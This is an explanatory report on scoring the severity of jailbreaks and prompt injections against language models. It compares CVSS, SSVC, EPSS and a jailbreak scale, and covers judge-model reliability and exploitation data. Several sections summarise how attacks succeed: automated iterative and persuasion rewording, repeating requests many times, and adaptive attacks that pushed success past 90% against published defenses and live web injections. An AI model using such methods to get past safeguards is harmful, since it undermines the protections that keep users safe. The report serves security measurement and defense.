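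Having an independent body maintain a severity scale doesn't settle who applies it. FIRST maintains CVSS, but Microsoft scores flaws in its own products. Its scores aren't always lenient, as EchoLeak showed. Under the process CNAS proposes, the government would assign the rating instead of the developer, but the government may have to defend its own response, as the administration did in June.

Resilient Cyber's larger worry is that every developer and regulator will adopt a different scale, leaving security teams to translate between them. That would be hard, because JEF ranks one of the secret and public jailbreaks above the other while AIVSS scores them the same, and no conversion table could turn the first result into the second. Even a single scale would need local adjustments, since, as Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak has different consequences in a customer service chatbot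 and in an agent with access to production systems. CJS has no axis for this difference, while AIVSS is built around it, so an organization could reasonably use CJS to rate the technique and the AIVSS factors to describe where it would do the most damage. It would have to keep the two results separate, because neither scheme includes a method for combining them.

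## Repeated tests and when to revise a rating

A severity rating describes an attack as it stood on the day someone scored it. Afterwards, developers change the model and its safeguards, attackers improve their methods, secret techniques become public, and other tools gain similar capabilities. Each change should affect a different part of the rating.

| What changes | CVSS 4.0 | SSVC | CJS |
|---|---|---|---|
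| The model or its safeguards | A separate score for the new version, or environmental metrics if one installation changed | Technical impact | Potentially all four axes |
| The attack method | Exploit Maturity, if a tool now simplifies the attack | Automatable | Ease of weaponization, and breadth if it works on more tasks |
| Public access to the method | Exploit Maturity | Exploitation | Discoverability |
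| What other tools can do | Nothing | Nothing | Capability gain |

In SSVC, "exploitation" records whether there is a public proof of concept or active use, and "automatable" records whether attackers can automate the attack. The table is inferred from how each scheme defines its terms, because none of the schemes describes these four changes for language models.

FIRST designed the CVSS base metrics to stay constant over time and the threat metrics to change, so a base score should change only if the rater made a mistake or learned something new about the flaw. That works for software with numbered versions, but a developer can change a hosted model's safeguards without changing its name. Fable 5 had a new classifier when it returned in July, so a June rating of Fable 5 may not apply to the July product.

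### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

In the CJS draft, Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's rating can fall while the model's behavior stays the same. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a vast number of Java programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Two of the draft's examples imagine a jailbroken model discovering Log4Shell in December 2021 and assume that no other tool could find it. In a third, a present-day model finds the same flaw. Anthropic considers the first two jailbreaks more severe. It rates the third CJS-0 because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability.

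Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10.0 since December 2021, because an unpatched server is as vulnerable as ever. Publicity moves ratings under the two schemes in opposite directions. Log4Shell's Exploit Maturity rose to the highest value once attackers started using it, but the same publicity led security companies to add it to their scanners, which removed any advantage a jailbroken model could offer.

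As in the Fable 5 dispute, a gain of zero on one known flaw doesn't settle the rating for flaws that no scanner detects.

The Log4Shell example suggests that a later assessment starts afresh, although the CJS rule against lowering a level could be read as a ban on any later reduction. The draft doesn't say when a new assessment is due.

### Three Claude models and 7,826 requests

Repeated tests can show whether a new model or safeguard has changed an attack's severity. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and added Fable 5.1 some months later.

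All three models were tested with two types of automated attack. In the iterative attack, another model rewrote each request based on the target's replies. In the persuasion attack, another model reworded each request once, without feedback. Five judge models then reviewed every answer that an initial scorer had flagged, and an attack counted as successful if at least four of them rated the answer harmful.

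| Success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative attack, answered requests only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion attack, answered requests only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model did worst overall. Part of Fable 5's advantage came from giving no answer to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the iterative attack worked about equally well on both, but the persuasion attack's success rate still differed clearly across all three models.

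Franco used a newer attacking model in the second round, which weakens the comparison with Fable 5.1. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole difference, partly because the gap under the iterative attack is "exactly zero" among answered requests. The study's own figures, 9.74% and 12.07%, contradict that. A better argument is that the iterative attack's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, which a stronger attacker is unlikely to cause.

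These results support re-testing after each release, by type of harm, instead of assuming that a newer model deserves a lower rating. The results are not severity scores, because the overall rate gives a request to infringe copyright the same weight as a request for help with child exploitation.

The study first appeared in mid-June, so Franco probably tested Fable 5 before Anthropic added the new classifier. The model's 0.28% success rate on cybersecurity requests may therefore not apply to the product customers have used since.

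### How much depends on the judge

The five judges in Franco's study varied widely in strictness. Of 6,840 flagged answers, GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The results therefore depend heavily on how many judges must agree.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
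| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough, but Fable 5.1 looks three times as bad as Opus 4.8 if all five judges must agree.

Weaker judges can produce much larger differences. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four small judges with human labels on 596 answers. The human majority considered about 45% of the answers harmful. The judges would have put the success rate at about 3%, 8%, 36% and 53%, based on the precision and recall that Gao reports. The highest figure came from a classifier trained for the task and the others from general-purpose models. Gao didn't tune the prompts for those three models, so better prompts might have helped.

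A panel of judges doesn't fully solve the problem, because judges can share the same errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints this share as 78%, apparently by swapping two percentages.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample, and on some types of request they were nearly unanimous but wrong. These judges were older, open models, so the result may not hold for Franco's panel, but people haven't checked Franco's figures on a large scale either.

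Errors by the judge can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result for one try per request:

Measured success rate = (true positive rate × true success rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true success rate))

In one example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It misses more harmful answers from one model and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A rating revised because of that gap would reflect the judge's errors rather than a real difference in how often the attacks succeed.

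Concern about judges has already held back one set of published results. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 models for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. It graded each model's safety without jailbreaks, then applied publicly known ones and measured the drop in safety, according to the *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*. MLCommons reports that no model kept its original safety rating under attack.

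Version 0.7, released in February 2026, contains no scores. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody had yet checked how reliable the judges were on each type of attack, so comparative results could mislead. They instead published a system for classifying attacks, with categories meant to keep their meaning as new attacks appear. Without stable categories, a model can seem to improve because the testers changed the mix of attacks.

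### The number of tries

Attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying again, as in the email case. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 5% chance per try and 20 tries, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

A published success rate of 5% is usually an average over many requests, however, and the same average can hide very different patterns.

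| How the 5% average arises | After 1 try | After 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance | 5% | 64% |
| Half the requests have a 10% chance, half have none | 5% | 44% |
| One request in 20 always works, the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

The ranking of attacks can therefore depend on whether success is measured over one try or many. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one of which did worse on the first try but had overtaken the other by the 15th. Their method estimates how the chance of success varies between requests and uses 100 tries per request to predict the success rate for 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points.

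Repeated attempts at the same request aren't independent in practice either. An attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds. But the developer may notice a burst of similar requests and block the account, which lowers that chance. The earlier estimate for three hostile emails doesn't account for either effect.

Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one gets more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack, which had 392 tries per request, and 31% for an established attack, which had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the small model Llama 2 7B with the randomness of its output turned up, and simply repeating each harmful request 50 times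 succeeded for 83% of the requests.

Repeating a test also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If the errors are independent and one flagged answer counts as a success, an attack tried 50 times has a 39% chance of appearing to succeed.

### Attackers who adapt to a defense

A low attack success rate may only mean that the testers didn't try hard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero, using fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defense, used large computing budgets, and ran a competition with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against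 most of the defenses. For two defenses that rely on extra instructions to the model, the success rate rose from as little as 1% under standard attacks to over 95%. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the results.

Real attacks can also look harmless until someone improves them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected prompt injections from live websites and replayed them against AI agents that browse the web. Unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker had up to 64 tries to revise them, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

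The revisions may not account for the whole increase, because the attacker also had 64 attempts instead of one. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success on every task, repeating the original injections 64 times would raise a 0.49% success rate to 27% and a 4.00% rate to 93%. Real chances vary between tasks, so repetition alone would probably achieve less. Running the original injections 64 times and comparing the results would show how much the revisions contributed.

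Other tests found smaller effects:

- In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptation raised the highest success rate, averaged across defenses, from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model.
- In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapted attacks on two kinds of defended web agent succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Most of the defenses had already failed at least 87% of the time against unadapted attacks, so adaptation had little left to add.
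- In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adapted attack did slightly worse than the standard one, at 2.6% against 4.2%. The defense controls an agent's tools from outside the model. The test used one handmade attack, so a more determined attacker might do better.

The length of a test matters as well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds in which the strongest defenses that relied on the model's own behavior held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A test that stopped after 200 rounds would have missed these failures. A separate filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

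A test that finds no successes can only put an upper limit on the true success rate, and more tries lower that limit. If the tries are independent, zero successes in 200 puts the limit at about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Zero in 15,000 lowers it to about 0.02%. Both limits apply only to the methods tested.

One alternative is to measure the attacker's effort directly. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organization FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. A cost is easier to interpret than a success rate without a stated budget, but it needs a date because AI models keep getting cheaper to run.

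### Attack complexity after automation

CVSS raters must choose a fixed Attack Complexity value, but the difficulty of attacking a language model can fall quickly. If a specialist needs three weeks of prompting to get past an assistant's safeguards, a rater might reasonably choose High. Two months later, someone could release a program that does the same work in ten minutes.

Changing the value to Low would make the base score depend on the state of attackers' tools, which FIRST reserves for the threat metrics. But if the value stayed at High, the description would no longer be accurate.

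FIRST's instructions partly solve this problem by requiring raters to assume that the attacker knows the target's weaknesses and default defenses well. A strict rater would therefore choose Low from the start if the three weeks were spent discovering a method that anyone could then reuse. High would still be right if every new attack needed fresh work against the target. When the program appears, the rater should record the change under Exploit Maturity, whose highest value covers both tools that simplify an attack and reports of actual attacks.

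Raters can't always tell in advance what someone will automate. In Franco's study, an attacking model did all the rewording without a human expert, so the description "needs a skilled prompter" may soon be out of date. CJS handles this better because raters can raise ease of weaponization in a later assessment.

### When to re-score and what to record

The evidence supports a simple procedure. Each rating should come with a record of:

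- the model version, the safeguards in place and the date
- the other tools and models that served as the baseline, with their versions
- the number of tries per request, and the attacker's model and budget
- the judge, the rule for counting a success, and the judge's error rate on a sample that people have labeled

The third item is hard to reconstruct later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. Without detailed logs, nobody can correct a comparison afterwards.

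The rater should reassess the rating if the developer releases a new version or changes a safeguard, someone publishes or automates the method, attackers start using it, a widely available tool matches its results, or a check shows that the judge was unreliable. The rater should revisit only the parts of the rating that the event affects.

A hypothetical jailbreak shows why the old scores should stay visible. It assumes that each CJS axis runs from 0 to 4.

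| Month | Event | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | A researcher reports the technique privately | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Total of 6 |
| May | Someone publishes a program that automates it | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Total of 13 |
| September | A free scanner matches its results | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

The model behaves the same way throughout. Someone who sees only September's rating might conclude that the developer overreacted in May, when the technique was public and far ahead of other tools.

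Existing rules cover only part of this procedure.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Publish the CVSS vector with the score | FIRST requires it |
| Update Exploit Maturity as evidence arrives | FIRST provides for it, but the metric is optional |
| Compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time of assessment | Anthropic's CJS draft requires it |
| Record the safeguards, tries, attacker's budget and judge | Inference from the test results |
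| Re-score after the five events | Inference, since the CJS draft names no triggers |
| Keep earlier scores visible | Inference from the Log4Shell example |

### Deadlines and contracts

Frequent revision causes problems when deadlines depend on ratings. Suppose a contract requires a vendor to fix Critical flaws within 15 days and High flaws within 60. If the rating drops from Critical to High on day 12, the vendor gains 45 days without doing anything. If it rises from High to Critical on day 20, the vendor has already missed the new deadline. Vendors and customers would have good reason to argue over every new test, and a vendor could look for a weaker model that matches a jailbreak's results just to lower the jailbreak's rating.

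Re-scoring also adds noise. Wunder and colleagues found that analysts often change their own ratings of a flaw that has not changed. A company that re-scored everything each quarter would therefore see many ratings change for no external reason. This is a strong reason to re-score only after a specific event, and then only the metrics it affects.

Contracts can also refer to a dated score. The first rating could set the deadline for a fix. A later increase could start a new, shorter deadline from the day of the revision, and a decrease could extend the deadline only if the customer agrees. The security team would still use the latest rating to decide what to work on each day. This arrangement favors customers, and a vendor would sometimes have to rush a fix for a jailbreak that no longer gives attackers anything new.

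## Using scores to rank and compare attacks

Most security teams use severity scores to rank flaws, assuming that a higher score means a more urgent problem. For ordinary software, researchers can test how well the scores predict exploitation, called their predictive validity, because several organizations record which flaws attackers exploit. This tests how people use CVSS more than CVSS itself, since FIRST says the score measures severity and not risk.

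### High scores and later exploitation

*Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, published by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci in 2014, was an influential early check on CVSS scores. It used a method that medical researchers had used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Those researchers compared how many people smoked among those with the disease and among similar people without it. Allodi and Massacci compared how many flaws had high CVSS scores among those that attackers had exploited and among similar flaws with no record of exploitation.

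One study found that choosing which flaws to fix by high score alone was no better than picking them at random. A public proof of concept was a significantly better warning sign, and an exploit on criminal markets was better still. The study predates CVSS version 3, but Resilient Cyber still cites the result as a reason not to set deadlines for fixes by severity alone.

More recent figures are compatible with a weak link between severity and exploitation. 0dayNews' *Vulnerability Guides* reports that 64% of the 1,812 flaws it tracks from CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) score below 9.0. A team that fixed only Critical flaws (9.0 or higher) would miss nearly two-thirds of these exploited flaws. But most flaws of any kind score below 9.0, so this doesn't show that the scores are useless. Suppose that 10% of all flaws are Critical and that attackers exploit 1.4% of all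 flaws. If 36% of the exploited flaws are Critical, a Critical flaw has about a 5% chance of exploitation and any other flaw about 1%. The rating would then help predict exploitation, even though about 95% of Critical flaws would never be exploited.

The 1.4% figure comes from the security company VulnCheck. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by November 13, more than twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%. For 2025, VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

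These percentages are rough. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, deliberately avoids dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. Catalogs also date a flaw from when they listed it, which may be long after the attacks began. Still, if the true share is near 1%, a rule that marks a third of all flaws as urgent will mostly produce false alarms.

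### Forecasting exploitation with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says the model uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw, along with data from organizations that watch for attacks, such as GreyNoise and Shadowserver.

Coverage and efficiency help to compare EPSS with CVSS as ways of choosing which flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a team fixes, and efficiency is the share of its fixes that went to exploited flaws. Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS version 3 can match the coverage of a CVSS-based strategy with one-eighth of the work. The hypothetical example below applies this to 10,000 flaws, of which attackers exploit 140.

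| How the team chooses | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws fixed | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5,600 | 78 | 56% | 1.4% |
| High and Critical CVSS scores | 5,600 | 112 | 80% | 2% |
| Highest EPSS probabilities | 700 | 112 | 80% | 16% |

The CVSS strategy does a little better than chance here, but it takes a lot of labor. Even with the EPSS strategy, 84% of the effort goes to flaws that nobody exploits, which is hard to avoid when exploitation is this rare.

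Resilient Cyber also mentions an 82% improvement in performance for version 3 of EPSS over earlier versions, which doesn't mean that EPSS is 82% better than CVSS. EPSS scores don't reflect how important a system is to the organization that runs it.

EPSS probably works less well for attacks on language models. It covers only flaws with CVE numbers, which excludes most jailbreaks. A product flaw such as EchoLeak gets a forecast, but sensors that recognize malicious network traffic may miss malicious instructions in an email. A low probability for such a flaw could mean that nobody is exploiting it or that the exploitation is going undetected.

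### CISA's directive of June 2026

CISA stopped relying on severity scores for US civilian agencies on June 10, 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive that those agencies must follow, bases the deadline for fixing a flaw on four questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
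- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers lead to one of five outcomes. This table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to applying the directive.

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
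| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

This table does not use CVSS. CISA's older directive for internet-facing systems, *BOD 19-02*, required agencies to fix "critical and high vulnerabilities" promptly. CISA has since revoked it, so agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). They can still consult the scores, for example to choose between two flaws with the same deadline. The fourth question also involves a simplified judgement of severity and partly overlaps with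 the CVSS impact metrics.

The new approach extends beyond the agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use, requires matching rules by December 7, around the time agencies must start meeting all the deadlines. CISA (2026) also announced that it would end its weekly bulletin of CVSS-based summaries on September 28.

Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that in CISA's first analysis at one large agency, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The directive's rules separate urgent cases from the rest much more sharply than a list where most flaws are High or Critical. But the figures don't show whether attackers later exploited the flaws the agency put off.

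The directive also depends on incomplete data. CISA says it publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, says CISA's data covers only 45.8% of them, which would leave agencies to judge automation and control themselves for the rest. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells a service to fill this gap.

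The KEV catalog can also lag behind attackers. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, and recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight of its flaws in 23 days. None of the eight was in the catalog on December 4, when *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) described the attacks. For an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed system but is hard to exploit automatically, the directive would allow 14 days for a fix instead of three and require no check for intruders.

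Analysts can also disagree when they have only four simple questions to answer. One example is the email assistant that leaks private messages in six attacks out of ten. A stranger can't log in to it but can send it text, so analysts could disagree about whether it is publicly exposed. CERT/CC defines a flaw as automatable if attackers can "reliably" automate the attack, and it is again unclear whether six in ten qualifies. The impact is also debatable, since CISA changed its own answer for EchoLeak from partial to total within days. If the flaw isn't in the KEV catalog, the deadline could be anything from three days to the next major upgrade, depending on the answers.

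CISA reduces this problem by answering three of the questions itself. Agencies that use its answers can disagree only about exposure, but a mistake by CISA would affect all of them.

### Exploitation records for attacks on language models

No public catalog appears to track exploited jailbreaks and prompt injections the way KEV tracks exploited software flaws. CISA identifies each KEV entry by its CVE number, so a jailbreak without one can't be listed. A prompt injection flaw in a product can be listed, but there are few such flaws to study. A keyword search in Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* found 330 AI-related CVE records for 2025, up from 168 a year earlier. Many of those may be conventional bugs, because the keywords include names of general machine-learning software such as PyTorch. The keywords don't include "Copilot", so the search may also have missed EchoLeak.

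The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and the research organization MITRE publishes case studies of attacks on AI systems in its ATLAS knowledge base. Chen and colleagues collected prompt injections from live websites, which shows that attackers are trying them. These records are useful, but none of them follows a fixed list of scored attacks and records which ones attackers use and which they ignore. Without data on the ignored attacks, nobody can tell whether the attacks in use had higher scores.

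Small numbers would be a problem even with perfect records. If attackers exploited AI flaws at the general rate of 1.4%, the 330 records would include four or five exploited flaws. The 56 attacks that Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored would include fewer than one on average, with a 45% chance of none. The real rate for language-model attacks could be much higher, since many require only copying text, but nobody has measured it.

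The predictive validity of CVSS, OWASP and the newer scales is therefore untested for these attacks. The poor results for ordinary software are a reason for caution, but they can't replace a test on these attacks, because people who use jailbreaks may choose their methods differently from people who break into servers. Model developers are in the best position to run such a test. They could score a set of known techniques, search their logs for each one over the next six months, and publish the counts. A test of severity would also need a measure of the damage each successful attack caused.

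### Eight prompt injections under two systems

Scores can still be compared with each other. If CVSS and the OWASP method both track how serious an attack is, they should put the same attacks in roughly the same order. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's averaged machine ratings for eight prompt injections allow a small test of this. The official OWASP method produces a severity band rather than a number, so the OWASP scores here are useful only for ordering the attacks. Attacks with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

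| Prompt injection | CVSS score | CVSS rank | OWASP score | OWASP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 3 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 2 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 7 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 7 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 6 | 1.9 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these eight attacks it is 0.24. Of the 28 possible pairs of attacks, 25 are tied in neither system. The two systems agree on which attack is worse in 15 of those pairs and disagree in 10.

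The sixth attack is rated Critical under OWASP and Medium under CVSS. This is partly because of where the category boundaries lie, since its CVSS score of 6.9 is only 0.1 below High. But the attack also ranks first under OWASP and ties for fourth under CVSS.

The choice of scoring system can change which attack a team handles first. In these eight cases, a team using CVSS would start with the fifth attack, while a team using OWASP would start with the sixth.

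There are far too few attacks to estimate how well the systems agree in general. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which includes both substantial disagreement and strong agreement. The correlation rises to 0.41 without the second attack and falls to −0.02 without the seventh.

The cause of the disagreement is also uncertain. The OWASP method includes likelihood and CVSS doesn't, so the two methods could rank attacks differently even if the raters made no mistakes. Random errors by the machine raters would lower the correlation too, and those raters agreed poorly on the CVSS bands of the same attacks. The data don't show which ranking is more accurate.

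### Sound and unsound comparisons

Averages can make a safer product look more dangerous. If a chatbot has one flaw that scores 9.8 and four that score 3.0, the average is 4.4. Fixing the four minor flaws raises the average to 9.8. The scores are also ordinal, which is why OWASP tells AIVSS users not to average them. A sound comparison counts the unfixed flaws in each severity band before and after the fixes, using the same scoring rules and amount of testing.

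A CVSS 3.1 score can't be compared directly with a version 4.0 score. NVD's vector for EchoLeak scores 7.5 in version 3.1, while the closest choices in version 4.0 give 8.7 for the same attack. Adding a fixed amount to old scores wouldn't make them comparable, because version 4.0 requires details that the old vector lacks. Anyone comparing an old flaw with a new one should score both from the facts under one version.

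It is harder to make a fair comparison between a general technique and a flaw in one product. The fifth prompt injection in the study scored 9.3, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak the same score, but the first score is for a method from a research paper and the second is for what an attacker could do to a particular assistant. A technique's consequences depend on the product, so a fair comparison would test the technique on the same assistant, with the same permissions and safeguards, and score the result. Techniques can also be compared with each other if they are all tested on the same set of products.

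People also treat an OWASP Top 10 ranking as a measure of severity, although the list ranks categories, not individual attacks. Prompt injection came first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions for language-model applications, and Resilient Cyber treats this as the judgement of hundreds of professionals that it is the most significant risk. But ranking first twice doesn't show that the danger stayed the same, since all the listed risks could have grown or shrunk together. A team can use the list to decide what to test for, then score each finding in its own product.

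Scores from an attack's discoverers need an independent check. A researcher may earn a larger bounty or more attention if the score is high, while a vendor usually benefits if it is low. A better approach is to give the same written description to several raters with no stake in the result, mix in other attacks for comparison, hide the discoverer's score until the raters have finished, and then publish the full range of scores and vectors. If only the discoverer's score is available, readers can treat its vector as a list of claims to check.

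### CVSS as a shared vocabulary

Most of the analysts Wunder and colleagues surveyed knew about CVSS's problems and still considered it useful. Resilient Cyber harshly criticizes deadlines based on CVSS but values the system as a common reference point for vendors, security teams and regulators.

Much of this value comes from the vector, which can reveal a disagreement without resolving it. For EchoLeak, the two vectors show exactly where Microsoft and NVD disagreed. The labels "critical" and "serious" alone would not have shown this.

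A forecast of exploitation can't replace a judgement about consequences. Suppose one flaw has a 2% chance of being exploited and would cost a company $10 million, while another has a 20% chance and would cost $100,000. The expected losses are $200,000 and $20,000, so the flaw less likely to be exploited deserves more attention. A team can't calculate expected loss by multiplying an EPSS probability by a CVSS score, because a score of 10 doesn't mean twice as much damage as a score of 5. The team needs its own estimate of the loss, and the CVSS impact metrics can help it work out what an attacker could read, change or shut down.

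Severity judgements are especially useful when a flaw is new. Attackers may not have exploited it yet, so its absence from KEV is weak evidence that it is safe. For a newly reported prompt injection, a vector with written reasons may be the only structured description a security team has.
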